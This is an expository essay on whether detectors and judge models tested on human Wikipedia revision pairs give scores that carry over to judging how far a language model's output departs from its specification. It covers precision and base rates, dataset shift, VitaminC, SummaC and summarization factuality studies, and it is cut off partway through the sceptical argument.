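# Whether detectors tested on human document revisions can judge how far an AI model's output departs from its instructions

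## Revisions, specifications and the detectors that compare them

Much of a language model's output is meant to follow a *specification*, which here means any text that governs that output. It may be a published account of how the model should behave, a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives to a model it deploys) or the instructions for a single task. Some departures from a specification matter and others do not, and people who rely on a model need a way to tell them apart. A *detector* is any procedure that takes two texts and labels the pair as materially different or not. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others are *judge models*, language models prompted to grade another model's output.

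A detector should be tested before it is trusted, and testing it requires pairs of texts whose correct labels are known. Human edits are a readily available source. When someone saves a change to a Wikipedia article, the site keeps both the old version and the new one. A passage before and after such an edit is called a *revision pair*. Some edits change what the passage claims, and many only tidy the wording. It is an open question whether a detector that separates these two kinds of edit can also reliably tell when a model's output departs in substance from its specification.

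OpenAI's Model Spec is a published specification that combines hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, with defaults, which they can (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI also explains why its models do not fully follow the document. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Models in use also meet situations that training did not cover, and a model that gave the right outputs in training for unintended reasons may behave differently in a new setting. System prompts are a different kind of specification. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that they usually carry operational details, such as the tools a model can use, while a model spec is written mainly for human readers and may not be available to the model while it works.

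### A refund clause and its variants

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service model whose system prompt contains the clause "Refunds are given within 30 days unless the item was opened." The table lists five texts to compare with this clause. The last two are replies to customers who want to return headphones.

| Text | Origin | Difference from the clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers have 30 days to claim a refund, provided they have not opened the item." | A person's edit | Cosmetic |
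| "Refunds are given within 14 days unless the item was opened." | A person's edit | Material: the period is shorter |
| "The shop gives refunds within 30 days." | A model's restatement | Material: the exception is gone |
| "You opened the item, but you are within 30 days, so I have issued your refund." | A model's reply | Material: the reply breaks the exception |
| "Yours are still sealed and only a week old, so expect the money on your card by Friday." | A model's reply | None that matters: the reply complies |

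A *divergence* is any difference between what a specification says or requires and what the output says or does. It is *material* if it changes what is claimed or required, and *cosmetic* if it changes only wording or layout. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) offer a workable test for statements of fact in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, where they count a Wikipedia edit as factual when it changes the verdict on some claim. For example, shortening a return period from 30 days to 14 makes the claim "a customer can return a sealed item after three weeks" false.

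The amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether a clause's meaning has changed or whether a reply complies with it. Changing 30 to 14 replaces two characters but shortens every customer's rights by more than half. The compliant reply in the last row shares almost no words with the clause, while the reply that breaks the clause repeats several of them. A detector that flagged every difference would give the shop too many harmless rewordings to review, and one that ignored small differences would miss the change from 30 to 14.

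Model output can relate to a specification in three ways. A *restatement* rewords the specification, as in the third row. A *derived text* is built from it, such as a summary of the shop's policies or the code behind a returns page. *Conduct* is a reply or action that should follow the specification, as in the last two rows.

Examples also differ in *provenance*, meaning how they came about. Some are human edits. Others are *rule-made errors*, which a fixed procedure inserts (such as a script that replaces every number with another), or *requested model errors*, which a model makes because someone asked or steered it to ("rewrite this clause and leave out one condition"). The errors a detector has to catch in use are *spontaneous model errors*, which a model makes in ordinary work without being asked.

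### Why researchers mine revisions

Revisions are available in large numbers. *WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) contains 43 million edits from Wikipedia's history in eight languages, each inserting or deleting a single phrase. *NewsEdits* (2021) contains 72 million small edits from the version histories of news articles.

People also made these edits for their own reasons. Faruqui and colleagues argue that this makes an inserted phrase informative, because the editor thought the sentence lacked something readers would want and that the phrase supplied it. Since nobody wrote the pair to test a machine, it should be free of the habits that appear when paid workers invent examples to order. However, when the team sorted 100 random insertions by hand, 13 were spam, vandalism or other mistakes.

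Labelling edits takes more work than collecting them. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) paired consecutive saved versions of Wikipedia articles, news stories and abstracts of scientific papers. This gave them 31,631 document revisions containing 196,987 edits, of which people labelled 4,018. In *Understanding How Humans Revise*, Raheja and Kumar (2022) explain that each edit is labelled with one intention, either to change the meaning or to improve the text in some other way, such as its grammar or clarity. Of the labelled edits, 22.3% changed the meaning.

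Agreement among the labellers was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, crowd workers who had passed strict qualifying tests scored 0.36, and the score rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the disputed edits. These scores probably understate how well people agree on whether an edit changed the meaning, because they cover six categories and many of the disputes were about which kind of cosmetic edit a change was.

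Spontaneous model errors are harder to collect. Chan notes that some violations go unnoticed, since users may not realise they have been manipulated, and that grading outputs against a specification at scale remains a challenge. No good figure exists for how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, had a judge model grade OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found compliance between 72% and 89%, but they caution that the prompts do not reflect how often each situation arises in practice. If one ordinary reply in 200 contained a material divergence, a team that wanted 500 examples would have to read about 100,000 replies closely enough to notice a missing exception.

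### Measuring a detector

Four quantities describe a detector that gives yes-or-no labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of material cases that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of cosmetic cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are in fact material. The fourth belongs to the population rather than the detector: the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are material. With sensitivity s, false alarm rate f and base rate b,

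precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Many detectors score each pair and flag those whose score passes a threshold. *AUC*, short for area under the curve, summarizes such a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random material case scores above a random cosmetic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The base rate doesn't affect AUC, because each comparison takes one case of each kind.

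The base rate has a large effect on precision. A constructed example in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies one classifier, with one threshold, to two populations. Its AUC is 0.934, its sensitivity 68% and its false alarm rate 4% in both.

| | Half the cases positive | 5% of the cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative cases | 100 and 100 | 100 and 1,900 |
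| Positives flagged | 68 | 68 |
| Negatives flagged | 4 | 76 |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% |

If "positive" is taken to mean "material", the left column could represent a balanced test set of revision pairs and the right column a week of the shop's customer service. The detector works equally well on both, but more than half of what it flags in the customer service week is harmless.

Detectors can make many errors even when they are tested on the same kind of revisions they were trained on. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand-labelled edits and tested it on other edits from the same collection. It found 69% of the edits that changed the meaning, but only 44% of the edits it flagged had done so.

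### Transfer of training and transfer of a score

People often confuse two questions: whether a detector trained on revision pairs works on model output, and whether a detector's score on revision pairs predicts its score on model output. The second question is about *transfer validity*, the degree to which accuracy measured on one population of cases holds on another.

Training on revisions might improve a detector's work on model output even if its score on revisions overstated how good that work was. A detector that did equally badly on both would have perfect transfer validity, because its score on revisions would match its score on model output. The question of whether scores on revisions predict performance on model output also applies to a judge model that nobody trained on either. The shop might prompt an off-the-shelf model to compare texts, find that it sorts human edits almost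 perfectly, and use it on replies on the assumption that it will be as accurate there.

A good deal can hang on that confidence, because measured error rates feed into further estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take a sample that people have labelled, measure on it how often a judge model errs in each direction, and use the result to correct the judge's raw count on new cases. In terms of divergences, a detector flags a share p = sb + f(1 − b) of all cases, so the true base rate is

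b = (p − f) / (s − f).

The detector in the table has s at 68% and f at 4%. If it flags 7.2% of the shop's replies, the formula gives the correct base rate of 5%. But if the shop measured those rates on revisions, and the false alarm rate on replies is really 8%, the detector flags 11% of replies. The formula then gives a base rate of about 11%, more than double the true 5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such instability when the judge model Mistral Large marked two smaller models' answers to the same benchmark questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, which is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right from wrong and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge scored 0.382 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.094 on Gemma 3 12B's, and chance could explain the second score. A second judge model showed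 a similar gap. On mathematics questions, the first judge scored 0.516 and 0.397, a difference that could be noise. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models in biology, one comparison confidently ranked the less accurate model higher.

That study tested transfer from one model's answers to another's, keeping the task, subject and judge the same. Moving from human edits to model output changes far more, so scores are unlikely to be generally steadier than they were in that study, although the contrast with mathematics suggests that much depends on the material.

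### Three ways in which populations differ

Statisticians have long studied how classifiers perform on cases unlike those used to test them. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that accuracy measured on held-out cases is then a biased guide to accuracy on the new cases, and describes the two most important forms of the problem.

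In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases changes but each case keeps its label. Suppose a detector catches 95% of changed numbers and 40% of dropped exceptions. If changed numbers make up 80% of the material edits in a set of revisions and dropped exceptions the rest, its sensitivity is 84%. If those proportions are reversed among the material divergences in model output, its sensitivity falls to 51%, although its rate for each type of error is the same. A tester who knew both mixes could correct for this by reporting a separate figure for each type.

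*Label shift* is a change in the base rate alone, with material and cosmetic cases each looking the same as before. It is the mildest form of shift here. Moreo points out that the detector's behaviour within each class stays the same, so sensitivity and the false alarm rate carry over. Precision changes, but the formula above gives the new value once someone has estimated the new base rate.

The third form, *concept shift*, is a change in what the label means. In a medical example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), doctors after 2020 might label certain cloudy patterns on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 where they would once have labelled them as bacterial pneumonia. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), such shifts can arise where classes depend on a frame of reference. The refund clause has two frames of reference,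 because a reply can be judged on whether it means the same thing as the clause or on whether it obeys it. The compliant reply about the sealed headphones clearly fails the first test but passes the second. The same pair of texts therefore gets opposite labels, and neither reweighting the cases nor adjusting the base rate can fix that.

There is no direct evidence of how far each of these shifts separates human revisions from model output. A brief search found no published study that validated a detector on human revisions and then measured the same detector on pairs of specifications and outputs. Guo and Wolfe did a different test, checking their grading rubrics on hypothetical responses that people had labelled. The arguments on either side therefore have to draw on studies of similar transfers in fields such as fact checking, summarization and bug detection, and most of those researchers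 were studying other questions.

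## The case that human revisions are a valid test

If a refund period shrinks from 30 days to 14, the clause means something different whether a shop manager or a language model typed the new number. The argument for testing detectors on human revisions builds on that point. It has four premises:

1. A material difference is a relation between two texts: one of them claims or requires something that the other does not.
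2. That relation does not depend on who wrote either text.
3. Revision pairs supply many real and subtle instances of it, along with cosmetic edits that look much the same.
4. A detector that scores well on such pairs has learned to recognize the relation.

If all four hold, the detector should also recognize the relation in text that a model wrote.

The first two premises are nearly definitions, at least for restatements and derived texts. In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues (2022) call a text factually consistent with its source if all the factual information it conveys is consistent with the information in the source. This definition doesn't depend on who wrote the text, and they applied it to eleven datasets, some with human-written texts and others with the output of summarization and dialogue models.

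The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A detector could do well on revisions by reacting to something that often accompanies a material edit, such as a changed digit. It would then do as well on model output only if models made the same kinds of change. Supporting this premise therefore requires evidence from detectors that still work on a different kind of text.

### Building VitaminC

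The best support for the third premise is VitaminC, a dataset that Schuster and colleagues built from Wikipedia's edit history to test whether fact-checking models detect changes in the evidence for a claim. They started with the 5,000 most-viewed English articles of January 2020, the articles these referred to, and the articles behind FEVER, an older collection of claims that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia. They took up to 500 recent revisions of each article, and in May 2020 they added all the articles on COVID-19. This gave them about 200 million revisions, and they stored every changed sentence in each one as a revision pair.

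There were too many sentence pairs for people to read, so a classifier trained on a small labelled set picked out those most likely to contain a factual change. Trained annotators examined 304,671 of these and marked 107,056, or 35%, as factual. That share is not the base rate for Wikipedia, because the classifier had already discarded most edits. The filter probably also made the test harder in one way and easier in another. The cosmetic edits it kept resembled factual ones, so they are harder to classify than typical cosmetic edits. But it also removed material edits that looked cosmetic, so the set may contain too few of the changes that a detector is most likely to miss.

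They count an edit as factual if it changes whether the sentence supports some claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. Removing a fact therefore counts, since a claim that the old sentence supported is now unsettled. Rewriting a sentence to call weight gain in spayed animals a superstition instead of a fact also counts. Replacing "stringent" with "drastic" does not count, and neither does swapping the order in which a sentence reports deaths and recoveries, although that moves several numbers.

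Seventy native English speakers then wrote claims for the factual edits. Where possible, they wrote two for each edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new sentence. For example, when an editor raised the Prius's total sales from 4.7 to 5.264 million, one claim said that it had sold less than 5 million and the other that it had sold more. The writers avoided copying exact values where they could, so that shared words would not reveal the answer. This seems to have worked, because a classifier that saw only the claims did no better than one that always answers "supported". The resulting dataset contains 325,724 claim-sentence pairs.

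Three more annotators independently labelled 2,000 pairs. Agreement among the four labels was 0.71, compared with 0.36 among the crowd workers who sorted edits by intention. The tasks differ, but people may find it easier to judge whether a sentence supports a particular claim than to classify an edit.

Real edits cluster around facts that change often. In a sample of 100 claims based on them, 48 concerned quantities. To widen the range, Schuster and colleagues added 163,180 pairs based on *synthetic revisions*. They gave people a false claim from FEVER and the sentence that refuted it, and asked them to edit the sentence so that it supported the claim. For true claims, they asked people to edit the supporting sentence so that it refuted the claim. Only 9% of the claims in the synthetic pairs concern quantities, and 58% concern people, places and other entities. Humans made the synthetic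 revisions too, but on request rather than to improve an article.

### Flagging factual edits

Schuster and colleagues tested how well several detectors separate factual edits from other edits. The table shows AUC multiplied by 100 and F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is averaged here over the two classes. ALBERT is a small pre-trained language model.

| Detector | Training data | AUC | F1 |
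|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | None, apart from a tuned threshold | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| ALBERT | PAWS (word-swapped sentences) | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| Averaged word meanings | VitaminC, changed words only | 79.9 | 68.6 |
| ALBERT | VitaminC, changed words only | 89.9 | 81.2 |
| ALBERT | VitaminC, full sentences | 92.0 | 83.2 |

Edit distance, the amount of changed text, beats guessing, but by much less than the trained models do. Edit size is also a limited guide when the revised text is a rule. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of question answering on Thai law, sorted amendments by hand into those that changed the rule a question depended on and those that changed only its phrasing. Models answered each question using either the law's current text or the version in force at the relevant time. When only the phrasing had changed, using the current text had almost no effect on scores, however large the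 edit. When the rule had changed, it lowered scores by 0.21 points for edits smaller than the median and 0.54 for larger ones. This shows that the distinction people draw between material and cosmetic edits can predict whether a model's answers get worse, although the study did not test detectors.

The last two rows of the table give less support to the fourth premise. ALBERT scored 89.9 when it saw only the words that had changed, and seeing the rest of the sentence added about two points. It could therefore get most of the achievable score without comparing what the two full sentences claim. A detector that relies on this shortcut could still be useful on restatements that stay close to the original wording, but the shortcut is not available for a freely worded summary, where almost every word has changed.

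### From revisions to other human text

A second task comes closer to testing the relation itself, because the detector must classify a single sentence as supporting a claim, refuting it or leaving it unsettled. A larger version of ALBERT trained only on FEVER scored 96% on FEVER, 84% on VitaminC's synthetic revisions and 59% on its real ones. Training on both FEVER and VitaminC raised the scores on synthetic and real revisions to 94% and 89%. Real revisions remained the hardest, which suggests that they test something synthetic ones miss.

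Training on revisions also helped on other datasets. The large model trained only on VitaminC scored 76% on FEVER and 79% on MNLI, a broad collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one implies the other. The model trained on MNLI scored 70% on FEVER, and the one trained on FEVER scored only 38% on MNLI. VitaminC training also raised accuracy from 73% to 83% on claims that competitors had devised to defeat FEVER-trained models, and from 36% to 43% on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. The ANLI score is still poor for a choice among three answers.

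These results make it less likely that the detectors had only learned the habits of Wikipedia editors. But the same model's score dropped from 89% on real revisions to 76% on FEVER, so the results do not show that scores carry over from one dataset to another. People also wrote most of the text in these tests.

### Natural edits and rule-made ones

PAWS, the training set in the second row of the table, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. One pair swaps the producer and the drummer of an album. People then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. A classifier trained on PAWS reached an F1 of 93 on held-out PAWS sentences but did no better than edit distance on real Wikipedia edits. Schuster and colleagues suspect it did poorly on the Wikipedia edits because PAWS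 swaps names, which is unlike what editors do.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found a similar failure in a much newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on claims whose numbers a program had altered in six ways, such as substituting a random value or turning an exact figure into a range. They then tested it on VitaminC's real numerical revisions, where the claim stays fixed and the number in the evidence changes.

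| Training of Qwen3-8B | Real revisions | Rule-made changes |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 91.0% | – |
| Rule-made changes | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| Real revisions | 98.1% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.2% |

Training on rule-made changes left the model worse at real revisions than it had been with no training. The reason seems to be that it had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". This check was enough for the rule-made changes because they moved the value well away from the evidence. The model therefore scored 97.5% without learning the relation, which contradicts the fourth premise.

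Both studies present natural edits as better test material than rule-made ones. But in the newer study, a model trained on real revisions scored about 17 points lower on rule-made changes than one trained on those changes, and neither kind of training example could replace the other. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of natural versus artificial editing, because the program altered claims while Wikipedia's editors altered evidence. Neither study measured how well natural edits represent a model's errors.

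### From revisions to model-written summaries

The nearest thing to direct support comes from research on news summaries. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used *language-inference models*, which estimate whether one sentence implies another, to detect summaries that make claims their source article does not support. Earlier attempts had done barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attributed this to the length of the input, because the models had trained on single sentences but had to judge whole articles.

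The SummaC method splits the article and its summary into sentences and scores each article sentence against each summary sentence. The simple version keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these. In one example the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67, and the low third score shows which sentence is unsupported. A second version replaces the step of picking the best score with a small trained layer that uses the whole spread of scores.

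They tested it on six datasets of summaries, nearly all written by models, which people had checked for consistency. The errors were mostly spontaneous ones. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of consistent summaries correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. With large language-inference models, the choice of training data had these effects:

| Training data | Simple version | Trained layer |
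|---|---|---|
| SNLI (image captions) | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| SNLI, MNLI and ANLI | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| VitaminC | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| MNLI | 70.9% | 73.0% |
| MNLI and VitaminC | 72.1% | 74.4% |

A model trained on Wikipedia revisions and the claims about them found errors in model-written summaries about as well as one trained on MNLI, and a model trained on both did best. The combined model also handled long input better, scoring 72.1% when it judged whole articles and summaries without splitting them, against 56.4% for the model trained on MNLI alone.

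This supports using revisions as training data more than using them as a test. Laban and colleagues did not test whether a model's score on VitaminC predicts its score on summaries. They chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset using its labelled summaries, which someone relying on revisions alone would not have. The comparison between training sets is also imperfect because the VitaminC models were versions of ALBERT, while the large model trained on MNLI was RoBERTa, so some of the differences may not be due to the data. The small trained layer learned from errors generated by rules.

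Even within news summaries, the best version scored 62.7% on one of the six datasets and 89.5% on another, so no single score on revisions could have predicted both.

SummaC also checks only whether the source supports each statement in the summary. Suppose the shop's policy had two sentences, "Refunds are given within 30 days" and "Opened items do not qualify." A summary that repeated only the first would pass, because the policy fully supports it. By VitaminC's definition, the same deletion is material because it leaves the claim "opened headphones cannot be returned" unsettled. Good results at finding unsupported statements are therefore weak evidence that a detector can find omissions.

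### The same detectors on both kinds of text

In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues ran the same detectors on VitaminC's claims and on eight sets of summaries and dialogue replies, most of them written by models. This lets us check more directly whether scores carry over. Scores for six of their nine main detectors appear below, with AUC again multiplied by 100.

| Detector | VitaminC | Average of the eight sets |
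|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained on VitaminC and MNLI | 97.9 | 80.6 |
| Language-inference model trained on ANLI | 88.3 | 80.8 |
| Generated questions, answered from both texts | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| BLEURT (learned similarity score) | 61.8 | 71.8 |
| Word overlap | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| FactCC (trained on rule-made errors) | 56.3 | 67.1 |

The three best detectors on VitaminC were also the three best on the other sets. Across all nine detectors, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Picking a detector by its VitaminC score would therefore have led to a good choice. However, the top two detectors changed places, and much of the agreement between the rankings comes from the wide gap between the three strong detectors and the six weak ones.

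The scores themselves did not carry over. SummaC's fell by 17 points, unsurprisingly, since it had been trained on VitaminC. The ANLI-trained model's fell by more than seven points even though it had not been trained on VitaminC, while BLEURT's rose by ten. Labelling errors may explain part of this, since Honovich and colleagues found them in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples. On this evidence, revisions can help to tell strong detectors from weak ones, but they do not give an error rate that holds for model output.

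Researchers continue to build on VitaminC. The fact-checking system *R2VC* (2026) trains on it and tests on FEVER, and one of the baselines in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) is a language-inference model trained on both VitaminC and PAWS. These uses assume some transfer, but results in *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) suggest that it can fail badly. *VeriTrail* included a detector whose language-inference model was trained on MNLI and VitaminC. Its balanced accuracy was 59.5% on claims from model-written summaries of novels and 50.1% on claims from answers about a large news collection. It rejected almost every claim in the news set, true or not. The novels averaged 118,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and the news collection had more than a million, so the length of the sources may explain much of the failure.

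Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied thresholds set on revisions to model output. Their method searches a set of passages for ones that support or refute a claim. They set its thresholds on VitaminC so that, when supporting evidence exists, the method returns at least one supporting passage 90% of the time, and likewise for refuting evidence. In a small pilot, they applied these thresholds unchanged to 194 claims from the answers of another language model, Qwen2.5-7B. A third model supplied the correct labels.

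The thresholds worked where evidence existed. The method found support for 17 of 18 claims and refuting passages for 35 of 36. Its verdicts were much worse. It labelled more than half of the claims without support as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. Most of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, of the kind a model makes when its search finds nothing useful. VitaminC has no such claims, because all of its claims come from edits that are relevant to them. The pilot is too small and unusual to establish how detectors handle ordinary errors, but it shows a model producing a common kind of statement for which the revisions provided no test.

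## The case that a score on human revisions does not carry over

Sceptics can agree that shortening a refund period changes the clause whoever types the new number. Their objection concerns what a detector's score measures, and it runs as follows:

1. Accuracy belongs to a detector together with a population of cases, not to the detector alone.
2. A detector uses whatever cues separate material from cosmetic cases in the population on which its makers developed it.
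3. Model output offers different cues.
4. A score on revisions is therefore no evidence of how accurate the detector will be on model output.

The opening premise is close to a definition. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a survey of research on detecting hallucinations (statements by a model that its source or the known facts do not support), write it as a formula. In simplified form, the score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

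S(d; B) = the average of μ(label given by d, correct label) over cases drawn from D,

where D is the benchmark's population of cases and μ is its scoring rule. Both belong to B, so the formula gives no value for the detector by itself. That alone does not rule out transfer, because a score from one population can still predict the score on another that resembles it in the right ways. The argument therefore depends on the claims about cues.

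*Lost in Speech* shows how an unintended cue can get into a test. Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh to introduce falsehoods, then trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals. The detectors saw one article at a time, without a source to compare it with. Because models had written all the false articles and none of the true ones, a detector could succeed just by recognizing machine prose. The team therefore tried the detectors on false stories that people had written and professional fact-checkers had exposed. The detectors reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.88, so they had learned more than machine style. But an analysis of the Russian stories found that they were also picking up machine style, some more than others.

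People wrote both versions in a revision pair, so a detector cannot use machine style as a cue to tell them apart. However, a detector developed only on human prose has never had to ignore machine style, which appears in both compliant and non-compliant replies from a model.

### Rule-made errors and real summaries

The best evidence that such differences matter comes from news summarization. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a detector called FactCC to find sentences in model-written summaries that conflict with the article. They had no large labelled collection to train it on, so they wrote a program to make one. The program took a sentence from a CNN or Daily Mail article and either paraphrased it, by translating it into another language and back, or changed its meaning, by replacing a name, number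 or pronoun or by adding or removing a "not". It also duplicated or deleted random words to imitate the noise in model-written text.

The team trained BERT, a small language model, on about a million of these examples and tested it on 503 sentences that summarization models wrote. The resulting model, FactCC, had a balanced accuracy of 74%. BERT trained on MNLI or FEVER instead, whose examples people wrote, scored 51% to 52%, barely better than guessing. Training on rule-made errors seemed to transfer well to the errors that summarization models make on their own.

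FactCC was developed using some of the same kind of summaries it was meant to check. Kryściński and colleagues designed the changes after studying the errors that summarizers made. They also kept the version of the detector, among those saved during training, that did best on 931 other sentences from real summaries. Even so, most of its remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to write as a rule for a program.

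Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined this transfer more closely by training three detectors on rule-made errors like FactCC's, and again on errors from a paraphrasing model. For the second set, they used the model's tenth-best paraphrase of each summary, which was more likely than its best one to contain a mistake. They then tested the detectors on new errors of the kind they were trained on and on real summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, which stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, which compress a BBC article into one freely worded sentence. The ranges cover the three detectors.

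| Training errors | News source | New errors of the same kind | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made | CNN/Daily Mail | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| Poor paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| Rule-made | XSum | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Poor paraphrases | XSum | 96–98% | 52–54% |

Performance on real errors thus ranged from moderate success to almost complete failure, despite a score of 96% on artificial ones. Errors generated by a model transferred no better than errors generated by a program, which suggests that using a model to produce the test errors is not enough to make them realistic.

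Goyal and Durrett also tracked the detectors' accuracy during training on the CNN/Daily Mail data. Accuracy on new artificial errors rose steadily, while accuracy on real summaries moved up and down. A developer who watched only the artificial score could have stopped training at a version that did poorly on real summaries.

The types of error help explain the gap. Goyal and Durrett read 100 XSum summaries by BART, then a leading summarizer, and found that 60% of its errors introduced information that was not in the article. FactCC's program took its replacement names and numbers from the article, so its swaps could not produce an invented event. Training on real errors helped much more than training on artificial ones. The best detector reached 79% with 2,000 labelled XSum summaries, although the artificial training sets had been at least twenty times larger.

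### Old summarizers and newer ones

Tests on real model errors can also go out of date. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine collections of summaries that people had checked for errors, and sorted the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predated the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the newest were BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table averages the balanced accuracy of four purpose-built detectors and of four ways of prompting ChatGPT to judge a summary.

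| Detectors | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest models | CNN/Daily Mail, newest models | XSum, oldest models | XSum, newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | 75% | 65% | 60% | 63% |
| Prompted ChatGPT | 71% | 55% | 56% | 57% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, both groups of detectors did much worse on the newer models' summaries. The purpose-built detectors dropped ten points, which a badly placed threshold cannot explain, because Tang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each age group of models. They attribute the drop to the older models making more obvious errors, such as repetition.

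About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries came from the oldest models, so a single overall score mostly measured how well a detector found errors that newer models rarely made. Which detector did better also depended on the models' age. QAFactEval beat an earlier detector, QuestEval, by 15 points on the oldest models' summaries but trailed it by two points on the newest models' summaries. This large lead disappeared even though the task and the news source stayed the same, whereas the comparison in *TRUE* suggested that rankings carry over better than scores do.

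The XSum results do not show the same decline, so newer errors are not always harder to find. Differences between annotators also make these comparisons less reliable. Tang and colleagues found 98 XSum summaries that two of the collections had labelled in opposite ways. BART and T5 are also long out of date, so the study is better evidence that detector scores become outdated than of how current detectors perform.

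### Sorting benchmarks by provenance

In 2026, Belikova and Rykov sorted hallucination benchmarks by how their errors came about. *Natural* benchmarks collect the errors that models make while doing the intended task. *Semi-natural* benchmarks also collect model errors, but under conditions that make them likely, such as withholding the passage needed to answer a question. *Synthetic* benchmarks contain errors that someone inserted with a program or asked a model to write. Human revisions fit none of these classes well, since the scheme is meant for model output.

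Belikova and Rykov argue that a score on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, because it may reflect side effects of how the errors were made. They did not run detectors on all three classes to test this. *HAD* (2025), which presents a detector trained on synthetic errors, also acknowledges that such errors cannot capture the full variety of natural ones.

The experiment in *Mycelium* shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rule and the answer key. It uses 154 examples of model output in which several annotators had marked the passages they considered wrong. Belikova and Rykov treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's marks against everyone else's. They used two answer keys, one containing the passages that most of the others had marked and a wider one containing those that at least one of them had marked. For the same marks, moving from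 the narrow key to the wide one lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.07 under a rule that requires identical boundaries, but raised it from 0.41 to 0.75 under a rule that accepts any mark inside a passage in the key. Two published scores can therefore differ a good deal because of how they were calculated, apart from any difference between human and model errors.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

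Some detectors use a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, instead of only the finished text. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors work on models they were not trained on. It used eight models from three families and seven benchmarks that included factual questions, mathematics and code. Each detector was trained on two of the families to separate true from false answers, then tested on the third.

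Four existing detectors of this type had average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. When Deng and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the benchmark, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.68. The detectors had therefore learned something about false answers, but in a form tied to the models they had seen. This is probably because each model arranges its hidden states differently, so a pattern that marks a false answer in one model may not mark one in another. The new method in *CHORD* uses relations among hidden states, such as the distances between them, and it averaged 0.80 on unseen model families.

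This failure of transfer has little bearing on detectors that compare a specification with an output, because they read text, and text does not change its format when a different model writes it. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) show in *Grounding Probes* how much difference this makes. They had a separate *observer* model read a set of source passages, a question and another model's answer, and trained a simple classifier on the observer's hidden states to detect unsupported answers. One such classifier worked on answers from six models, with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.89 depending on the observer. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02.

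The ranking carried over better than the yes-or-no labels. At its standard threshold, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.76 on the full set of test answers, about 35% of which contained unsupported content. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two models whose answers contained such content only about 10% of the time.

### The premise about human edits

None of these failures involved human revisions. Goyal and Durrett tested transfer from artificial errors to real ones, Tang and colleagues from older models' errors to newer ones, and Deng and colleagues from one model's hidden states to another's. To reach a conclusion about revisions, the sceptic must also assume that human edits differ from model errors at least as much as rule-generated errors do.

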